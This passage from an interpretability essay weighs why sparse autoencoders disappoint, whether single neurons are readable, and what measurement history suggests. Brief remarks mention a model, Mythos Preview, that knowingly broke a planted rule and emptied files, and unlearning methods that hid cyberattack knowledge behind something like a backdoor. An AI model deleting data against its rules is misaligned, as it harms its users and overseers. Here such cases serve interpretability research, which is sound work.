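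### Blaming linearity

SAEs may disappoint for a more radical reason: models may not store the relevant concepts as directions, just as the small recurrent networks stored a symbol's position by size. If so, linear probes should do badly on the same tasks and non-linear probes should do better. But the linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect, and the method that beat the SAE in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests was often linear too.

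This means there was a useful direction that the SAE failed to provide, so a lack of useful directions can't explain these failures. It doesn't prove that the models store these concepts linearly, because a probe can succeed even if they don't. Linearity could still be false for other concepts, including ones nobody has a probe for.

| What is at fault | What this predicts that the others don't | Evidence by late 2026 |
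|---|---|---|
| The labels | The same SAE works well once its latents have better labels | Much better detection; better steering, but on different and perhaps easier concepts |
| The dictionary | A better dictionary beats linear probes on new combinations of concepts | True of artificial data with up to 500 concepts; untested on natural text |
| The choice of job | SAEs beat other methods at finding concepts nobody named in advance | Mixed |
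| The choice of test | Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help a probe on unfamiliar data | False for a single artificial concept; unknown for harmful intent |
| Linearity | Linear probes fail where non-linear ones succeed | False for harmful intent |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Smith and colleagues guessed that a mixture of causes produced their own result. The evidence is strongest against current dictionaries, since most of the SAEs Korznikov and colleagues tested also did badly on artificial data, where neither linearity nor superposition could be at fault.

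### What two failures do to a core claim

A calculation shows how much such failures should count against the idea behind a tool. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a model stores its concepts as overlapping directions, and 0.5 to the claim that an SAE is good enough to find them, and treats the two claims as independent. If both are true, the SAE has a 0.1 chance of failing at some task. Otherwise, it has a 0.8 chance. If the SAE fails, the probability of the first claim falls from 0.7 to about 0.57, and that of the second falls from 0.5 to about 0.28.

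| | Before | Chance of failure | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h true, SAE good enough | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| h true, SAE not good enough | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.505 |
| h false, SAE good enough | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.216 |
| h false, SAE not good enough | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.216 |

The last column divides each value in the previous column by that column's total, 0.555. In the last column, the first two rows add up to 0.57, the new probability of h, and the first and third add up to 0.28, the new probability of a. Both probabilities have fallen, but the result counts more against the tool because the researcher trusted it less to begin with.

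Suppose someone builds a better SAE, and the researcher gives it a 0.9 chance of being good enough. If it fails too, h falls from 0.57 to 0.22. In general, a failure multiplies the odds on h by 1 − 0.875t and a success multiplies them by 1 + 3.5t, where t is the chance the researcher gives the tool of being good enough.

| Trust in the second tool | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
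| h after a second failure | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| h after a success instead | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

While a tool is poor, people can reasonably blame it for every failure, so the failures don't count against the idea behind it. Improving the tool therefore makes it a better test of that idea. Someone who improves a tool because they believe in superposition also makes it easier to find out if they are wrong.

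Repeating the test with the same poor tool doesn't have this effect. If the first SAE fails at three tasks, h falls only to 0.54, and further failures barely lower it because they all have the same likely explanation. If three separate SAEs fail, each with an independent 0.5 chance of being good enough, h falls to 0.29. This matters for the 2025 results because all three studies relied mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with SAEs for a Llama model, so their study is the most informative of the three about SAEs in general.

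The calculation also depends heavily on where the 0.9 comes from. If the researcher trusts the new SAE only because it is new, its failure is weak evidence against h. Mayo would insist that the trust come from a separate test, such as one on artificial data with planted directions. Current SAEs don't do well enough on such tests to justify 0.9. With a trust of only 0.1, one failure would lower the probability of h from 0.70 to 0.68, so I don't think these results are much of a reason to give up superposition, though they are a better reason not to rely on SAEs.

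### Signs of a bad rescue

Blaming a tool can also become a habit. The philosopher Imre Lakatos allowed scientists to protect a core idea from failures, but only while the changes they made to protect it kept predicting something new. Both of Le Verrier's unseen planets met this condition, because he predicted that each would be in a particular region of the sky, where anyone with a good telescope could look for it. By this standard, proposing Vulcan was reasonable, even though the proposal turned out to be wrong.

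The hypothesis that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit would have become a bad one if its supporters had answered every failed search by making the planet smaller and fainter. A planet too faint to see would still account for the orbit, but only because they had chosen its mass and distance to fit. They would have had no new prediction to test and no other way to check whether the planet existed.

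Barin-Pacela and colleagues avoided this. They first suspected the encoder, which implied that a slower search would repair the SAE's readings. When that search didn't work, they blamed the dictionary instead. The new diagnosis can also be tested, but if larger and better dictionaries fail too, moving the blame again will be harder to justify. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the team behind the 113 datasets, says it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious kind of SAE, but warns against confusing this with a belief that current SAEs are great.

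Another warning sign is a claim that covers less after each failure. Early hopes for SAEs included a complete list of a model's concepts, while many researchers would now settle for a tool that suggests hypotheses. Narrowing a claim can be justified if the reason for the new limit also predicts where the claim will fail. Huygens restricted the pendulum formula to small swings, and his reason for doing so let experimenters predict when the formula would fail. Peng and colleagues also give a reason for narrowing the claims about SAEs, which is that a reconstruction loses information. That would have predicted the poor results on probing, but it doesn't show that SAEs are better than other methods at discovery, which needs separate evidence.

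The claim that a latent in Mythos Preview represents "guilt" could face the same problem. If the latent stayed inactive while the model knowingly broke a rule that researchers had planted, a defender might reply that it responds only to guilt about damaging files. That reply would be fair if the defender then correctly predicted that the latent would be active when the model wrongly deleted a database. But if the latent stayed inactive there too, and the defender narrowed the claim to guilt about emptying files, the claim would cover little more than the transcript that had suggested it.

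## Rechecking a founding assumption: can single neurons be read?

Researchers who blame an SAE's labels or its dictionary still assume that they need an SAE. That assumption is based on an older finding that single neurons are mostly unreadable. Several groups rechecked this finding in 2026.

The best-known evidence was the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two studies from 2023 suggested that neurons in language models were even harder to interpret. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a person scored neurons on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, had an explanation that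 captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

Nick Cammarata had worked on the early Inception v1 research and started the OpenAI project. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata published a long essay arguing that researchers in the field had misread their own evidence.

### The old examples in Inception v1

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Almost any two objects share some shape, so this explanation needs its own test. If it is right, the neuron should respond to a V in pictures with no cat or car, but not to cats photographed from angles where no V is visible.

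A second example came from a 2020 paper on the same network. A car detector seemed to pass its information to a set of unrelated dog neurons, and researchers supposed that the network was storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind in the 2020 paper and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and Cammarata knows of no other published since. If there has been none, people drew a general lesson about neural networks from a single published circuit.

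The essay attributes the uninterpretable neurons in Inception v1 to weak tools and an old architecture that made the later layers overflow. When Cammarata first studied the network, almost no neuron in its last layer was interpretable. In a version retrained with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the most informative experiment in the essay because the two theories predict different results. If a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron, the small versions should have had more neurons like the cat-and-car one. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one has several for different kinds. Cammarata decided what counted as readable, but has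 put the improved network's neurons online for others to browse.

None of this explains the 2023 results on language models. Bricken and colleagues had found neurons with several meanings even in networks where superposition was impossible, so their evidence did not depend on the example of the car and the dogs.

### Few neurons at a time

Most of the 2026 work concerns the neurons in a language model's MLP layers. Each of these layers computes a long list of hidden activations, one for each neuron. It then multiplies the list by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, a shorter list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. A neuron with activation *a* therefore adds *a* × **w** to the residual stream, where **w** is a fixed vector for that neuron.

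Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the layer's output, after the matrix had already mixed the neurons together. They went back to the hidden activations. Their test, on Llama 3.1 8B, was whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that after "The secretaries near the cars" it prefers "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top few, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. The score was

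faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with nothing) / (lead in the full model − lead with nothing)

Here "lead" is how far the right verb is ahead of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If the lead is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with the chosen neurons, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of a model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Using hidden activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. That method treats nonlinear parts of the model as linear, but the team scored the circuits in the original model, so a poor approximation couldn't have made 200 neurons look sufficient if they weren't. On a question that requires going from a city to its state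 and then to the state's capital, they also found small groups of neurons for each step, and could change the answer by steering them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went beyond the narrow task of choosing between two verb forms and asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many groups of neurons, or experts, in each layer. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the probability the model gives to the correct next token would typically fall by about 6 per cent.

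An average like this can hide the disappearance of rare concepts. Suppose a concept matters for one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.0005, so a hundred such concepts could disappear and the increase would still be within the 2.9 per cent. If the concept of guilt depends on weak activations, this experiment could easily have missed its disappearance.

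The figure also comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed went up.

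| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The Goodfire figure has problems too. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12 per cent. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since a neuron that receives only certain tokens cannot respond to others. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens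 instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

These counts make it hard to call the whole model readable, because someone who wanted to follow everything behind a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to read 286,000 neurons. They don't measure whether each neuron makes sense.

### What counts as one job

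Cammarata's most quoted figure, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job for each pole, and many of those neurons could still do two different jobs.

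The figure also depends on whether an auditor counts a neuron's weaker activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the figure as precise.

A made-up version of that neuron shows how much the choice matters. Across 1,000 tokens, its activation is 10 once, on "Titanic", 1 on 200 tokens about ships and travel, and 0 on the rest. The description "Titanic" predicts the strong activation but accounts for at most 37 per cent of the variation, because the weak activations add up. The neuron is therefore uninterpretable by OpenAI's most generous standard in 2023, which required a description to account for half the variation, but an auditor in 2026 who looked only at strong activations would call it interpretable.

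So both the model and the standard changed as the figure rose from 1.7 to 90 per cent. Applying the 2023 score to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 audit to GPT-2 would separate the effects of the two changes. The newer standard has some support, because Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in its highest or lowest 3 per cent. That support is weaker for dense models, which need many more of their neurons.

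Deciding which patterns count as a single job for a neuron is harder than choosing a cutoff. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look polysemantic have grown by "recursive generalization", in which each new pattern extends an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but enough reasonable steps could connect nearly any two patterns. Watching the neuron change during training helps, because it shows whether the neuron took those steps or someone found the connection afterwards.

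Tigges and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by looking at what a neuron does in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it, and group its activity into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

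Other researchers start from the opposite premise but do something similar. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes many neurons as polysemantic and uses several AI agents to split each one's activity into several meanings. In three open models, its explanations matched the neurons' activity better than explanations written in one pass. The descriptions "polysemantic, with a few separable meanings" and "one main job with offshoots" may often fit the same neuron.

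A null control would make the percentages easier to interpret. Researchers could build fake neurons by combining the top texts of two unrelated real ones, then count how often the auditor decides that a fake neuron has one job. If the auditor correctly identified every real neuron with one job, a reported 90 per cent would mean a true figure of about 83 per cent if it misjudged 40 per cent of the fakes, and 50 per cent if it misjudged 80 per cent of them.

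### Descriptions written by language models

Researchers have hundreds of thousands of neurons to describe, so they leave most of the writing to language models. Goodfire's agents run experiments on a neuron and then write a description, which Tigges and colleagues test against the neuron's behaviour. This test is better than a rubric because a description that merely sounds plausible will lead to wrong predictions.

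In one test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the non-firing passages were random text, but random text makes this fairly easy. The description "texts about ships" would score well for the Titanic neuron even if the neuron fired for no other ship. Passages about the *Lusitania* would be a harder test. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, a judge that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage will make about 50 false predictions of firing for each correct one.

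For a stricter test, they replaced a neuron's activations with those the judge had predicted, token by token, from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron that such a method could repair. The agents also used descriptions to write new texts, which activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the agents had to go beyond the texts they had already seen, this is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly. It is weaker evidence about where the neuron stops responding.

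Labels without such tests deserve less trust. The *Neuron Persona Library* reports how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. Another language model sorted and labelled the replies, and no person has checked its labels. Each push also added a large vector, 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as the model's typical activation at that layer, so the replies may reveal little about what the neurons normally do.

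### Reading what a neuron adds

All these descriptions concern what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that produced the score of 0 out of 14.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, and its output adds the word "John". Judged only by when it fires, it looks like another neuron that responds to unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

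Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

Part of this simplicity comes from the architecture. A neuron's inputs can vary endlessly, but its output can only add or subtract some amount of **w**. The finding of 1 per cent is therefore about whether **w** mixes concepts, not whether the neuron fires for only one reason. Which of these matters depends on the task. Someone explaining why the model wrote "John" can treat the neuron as having a single meaning, but a safety team using it to detect password cracking would wrongly flag Bible study, because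 the neuron fires there too.

To put **w** into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case it gives the effect of a small change in each number at one layer on the numbers the model computes later. The slopes differ from one position in a text to the next, so the lens takes the average over a large number N of positions and applies it to the vector:

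J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N, and the reading of **w** comes from J̄**w**

The average gives each vector one reading at each layer, whatever the text. Suppose a neuron's output promotes "John" at 90 positions in 100 and "whale" at the other 10, equally strongly. The average promotes "John" at 0.9 and "whale" at 0.1, so a reader could easily call this a John neuron. If the output promotes a word at half the positions and suppresses it equally at the rest, the average is zero and the neuron seems to have no effect on that word. The lens can therefore make neurons look simpler than they are. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off, a test that doesn't rely on the average.

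In October, Anthropic's interpretability team also reported that some positions have very noisy slopes, which corrupt the average. A revised version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still produces a single linear map for each layer.

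The lens is also limited in scope, because Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words. They think a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies these concepts. A neuron that helps with that processing may have no reading in words.

Reading neurons through the J-lens still relies on the assumption that concepts are directions, so researchers who give up SAEs because they doubt that assumption don't avoid it by switching. But the J-lens doesn't use the SAE's dictionary or sparsity penalty, which is an advantage when a finding needs a second check.

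### Three claims that people run together

In much of the argument over the Goodfire essay, people conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that neurons are readable, that superposition is false, and that SAEs are unnecessary.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda on how superposition and polysemanticity are related. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it, because a network could store few concepts along directions that don't line up with its neurons. If every neuron in a layer were readable at every activation strength, that would rule out superposition, but only in that layer. Checking only strong activations isn't enough, because a concept spread evenly over 100 neurons, with a total length of 1, gives each of them an activation of just 0.1, which the check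 would miss.

Readable neurons make superposition more likely elsewhere in the model. The 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and according to Shone and Dunlap, each neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If only one in 100 of these neurons represented a distinct concept, the stream would have to carry about 4,600 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. Their directions would have to overlap, unless many of the concepts were mixtures of a smaller set.

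| Evidence | Neurons are readable | Superposition is false | SAEs are unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v1, retrained at many sizes | Yes, in an image model | The best evidence for this so far | Only indirectly |
| About 200 neurons control verb agreement | Not directly, since few neurons need not be clear ones | No | Yes, for tracing this kind of circuit |
| About 90 per cent of poles have one main job | Yes, for strong activations | Weakly | No |
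| Descriptions predict and simulate firing | Yes, for strong activations | No | A little |
| Outputs keep their meaning across layers | Yes | Somewhat against, in the residual stream | A little |
| Larger models need more neurons per token | No bearing on single neurons | No | No |

The published criticism is mostly about how much follows from the first claim. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's interview, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" was fair for an informal essay in October, but less so after Goodfire published its experiments in November, as did Shone and Dunlap. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. That is compatible with readable neurons, much as an engineer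 can know what every transistor in a chip does without knowing how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Nanda found the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Cammarata has since said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the results apply to models with unpublished architectures, though it seems reasonable to expect some of them to carry over. The same post goes back to why people wanted interpretability in the first place, which was partly to anticipate bad behaviour in situations that nobody had tested. Descriptions that do well on ordinary text have yet to show that they can do this.

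### Neurons against trained detectors

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for practical safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons in open models using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of what they added.

For detecting harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a search by keyword or similarity, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also been compared with trained classifiers in 2025. A trained classifier can weight every number in an activation for the task, so it would be surprising if a few neurons or SAE features beat it. Neurons are more useful where labelled examples don't exist. For instance, nobody has a reliable set of texts in which a model did or didn't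 feel guilty, but a researcher could still search for neurons that promote words about wrongdoing and check whether they were active when Mythos Preview emptied the files.

Neurons did better at steering, where they performed about as well as trained methods. But researchers would need to compare neurons and SAEs directly on tasks like these to decide whether neurons can replace SAEs. Arora and colleagues' result covers only circuit tracing, and their comparison used one family of SAEs in Llama and another in Gemma.

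Neurons have a clearer advantage when a model changes. Further training can leave an SAE's dictionary out of date, and training a new one takes more computing and may produce different latents. The neurons stay in place, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each one before and after. In models deliberately given hidden behaviours, the changed neurons helped an auditor identify those behaviours. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it.

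## Choosing between better tools and better foundations

Reading neurons directly gives researchers another tool, but they still have to decide whether to keep improving their tools or look for a better account of what the tools measure. People who worked on thermometers had the same choice for about a century, and they made most of their progress without a secure account of what thermometers measure.

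A mercury thermometer measures temperature by the length of a column of mercury. To check that mercury expands evenly, someone would have to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Anyone who measures an unknown quantity X through an observable quantity Y relies on a law X = f(Y), and can't test that law without already knowing some values of X.

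The circularity mattered in practice because three thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings at intermediate temperatures, even though all three read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions in between.

| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should settle at 50, and mercury came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could check without a thermometer.

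### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same kind agree with one another. He compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass, using an air thermometer as the common reference.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in white glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.4 | 149.8 |
| 200 | 201.3 | 199.7 |
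| 250 | 253.0 | 250.1 |
| 300 | 305.7 | 301.1 |
| 350 | 360.5 | 354.0 |

Both mercury thermometers were correct at 0 and 100 degrees, but they differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities.

The only theory the test needs is that a thing has one temperature at a time, so two instruments that give different temperatures for the same thing at the same time can't both be right. The test can therefore rule an instrument out, but it can't show that an instrument that passes is correct, because all air thermometers might be wrong in the same way.

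William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, provided an independent check by defining temperature in terms of the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out, without reference to any liquid or gas. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, credits Thomson and James Joule with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes.

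### Correcting an instrument with itself

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Joule and Thomson pushed gases through a porous plug and measured how much their temperature changed. The change shows how far a real gas departs from an ideal one, but they had to measure it with ordinary thermometers, whose accuracy was in question.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they can't justify, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the standard. Chang's example is a pair of scratched glasses. A short-sighted person can't see the scratches with the glasses off, but can see them by wearing the glasses and looking in a mirror. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang says people expect true science to start from a firm foundation, which is "what I see NOT happening in the practice of science".

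The method worked for gases because the correction was small. Suppose a thermometer reads 300 degrees and its correction is 2 per cent of the true temperature T, so that T = 300 + 0.02T. A physicist who doesn't know T can start by taking 2 per cent of 300, which gives an estimate of 306. Repeating the calculation with 306 gives 306.12, and repeating it again gives 306.1224. Each round cuts the remaining error to a fiftieth of its previous size. If the correction were 120 per cent of T, the same steps would give 660, then 1,092, and the estimates would keep growing.

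Small corrections make the steps converge, but not necessarily on the right answer. If the physicist wrongly believed that the correction was 3 per cent, the steps would still converge, but on 309.3. Thomson's definition mattered because it gave a reason to use one correction instead of another.

SAEs fail Regnault's test. Two large dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared 30 per cent of their latents, though the seed should matter no more than the kind of glass in a thermometer. Researchers have still used SAEs to correct assumptions behind SAEs. Engels and colleagues, for example, grouped SAE latents and found that models represent weekdays and months as circles, which contradicts the assumption that each concept has its own direction. But when most of a dictionary changes from one training run to the next, the corrections aren't small, and nobody has shown that repeating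 them produces a stable result.

Progress is also harder to define in interpretability. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, objects that Chang lets people judge for themselves whether their activities are coherent, and that he is vague about what limits that judgement. Regnault had a measured difference of 6.5 degrees, which no one's judgement could change. Interpretability researchers can count matching latents, but they have no agreed measure of how much better they understand a model.

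### Anomalies and crises

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists usually don't question their foundations, and are mostly right not to. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called the shared theories, methods and standards of a field its paradigm. In periods of normal science, researchers use the paradigm to solve puzzles. They can't explain some results this way, and these anomalies build up. If enough important ones remain, the field enters a crisis, researchers start to argue about fundamentals, and eventually most of them move to a new paradigm.

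An anomaly can go unsolved for a long time without causing a crisis. Newton calculated the speed of sound by assuming that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. This gives about 280 metres a second at freezing point, but the real figure is 331. Physicists kept Newton's mechanics, and more than a century later Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that squeezing warms the air, which raises the calculated speed by 18 per cent. Mercury's orbit was also an anomaly for Newton's theory, but in that case the theory itself was wrong. Kuhn used both cases to argue that scientists can't treat every anomaly as a reason to start again.

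Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open problems in interpretability, thinks the field reached a crisis in 2025. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability took its paradigm from neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things and methods such as finding out what excites a neuron and switching parts off. Sharkey sees two waves of work within that paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mainly studied neurons, until neurons with several meanings brought that work to a crisis. The second began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition, and researchers soon adopted SAEs.

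Neuroscientists had published on sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, in 1996, and had known about cells with several meanings since perhaps 1998. According to Sharkey, interpretability researchers got out of their first crisis by borrowing sparse coding from neuroscience.

Sharkey's list of anomalies in the second wave includes splitting, absorption and the circles, as well as deeper gaps. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the thing an SAE is supposed to find. The theory doesn't explain why some features are close together and others far apart. Researchers also have several incompatible ways of describing a representation spread over more than one layer. Sharkey thinks the poor results that Smith and colleagues published in March 2025 finally pushed the field into crisis, though some good work continued within the second wave.

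Other researchers doubt that interpretability has a good paradigm. Daniel Tan argues that a good paradigm should explain the existing evidence, apply widely and give later researchers something to build on. Tan rates superposition fairly well by this standard. He rates the linear representation hypothesis poorly because it mostly explains results after the fact and does little to show why a search failed.

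The two views are closer than they sound. In a discussion below Sharkey's essay, the researcher Adam Shai asked what anyone should do differently if Sharkey was right, and Sharkey was not sure that they should change anything. Kuhn's scheme describes how fields change, but a researcher inside a field can't easily tell a crisis from a run of hard puzzles. A crisis can also start from a mistake. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence about neurons, part of what ended the first wave was not a real anomaly. Cammarata wants to go back to "rapid normal science" on the network itself, with AI agents running many of the experiments.

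### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Sharkey's own proposal is to take apart a network's parameters, the learned numbers that stay fixed after training, instead of the activations that change with every input. The aim is to write the full list of parameters θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Many sets of components add up to θ, so the method looks for a set in which each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. Sharkey calls such components mechanisms. If one of them stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference on texts that don't use that fact.

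Take a layer that doubles its first input, which is on for texts about the sky, and triples its second, which is on for texts about grass. Its weights can be split in two ways:

| | First component | Second component | Needed for a sky text |
|---|---|---|---|
| By job | Doubles the first input, ignores the second | Ignores the first input, triples the second | First only |
| In half | Multiplies the inputs by 1 and 1.5 | Multiplies the inputs by 1 and 1.5 | Both |

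Both splits add up to the original layer. The method prefers the first because it needs only one component at a time.

The weekday circle shows what this could add. Suppose a layer moves each day on to the next by rotating the circle through 51.4 degrees, and someone tries to split this two-dimensional operation into two simpler pieces that each respond to a single direction. Each piece would be inactive only for inputs at right angles to its direction. No two of the seven days lie on the same line through the centre, so each piece would be inactive for at most one day, and at least five days would use both pieces. The two pieces nearly always work together, which is a reason to count them as one mechanism. An SAE's list of seven latents gives no comparable reason to group the latents.

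Sharkey also expects the method to prevent splitting and absorption. An SAE can add a "red square" latent whenever that lowers its penalty. Parameter components have to add up to the network's weights, so a new component must take its weights from the others. The method still has to balance having few components against having simple ones, and a different balance could give different mechanisms. In 2025 Sharkey said the existing methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to show that they solve these problems in practice.

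Shai also doubted that this was a new foundation. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter", and it read almost as well. Sharkey replied that the approach was not yet a third wave, and that it naturally resembled the second wave because it was meant to fix that wave's anomalies. The important difference is that the weights limit the results the method can give. Regnault's test could settle whether that limit is strong enough to produce the same components from one run to the next.

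### What each new SAE predicted

Lakatos applied the demand for new predictions to whole series of repairs. In his terms, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate known facts.

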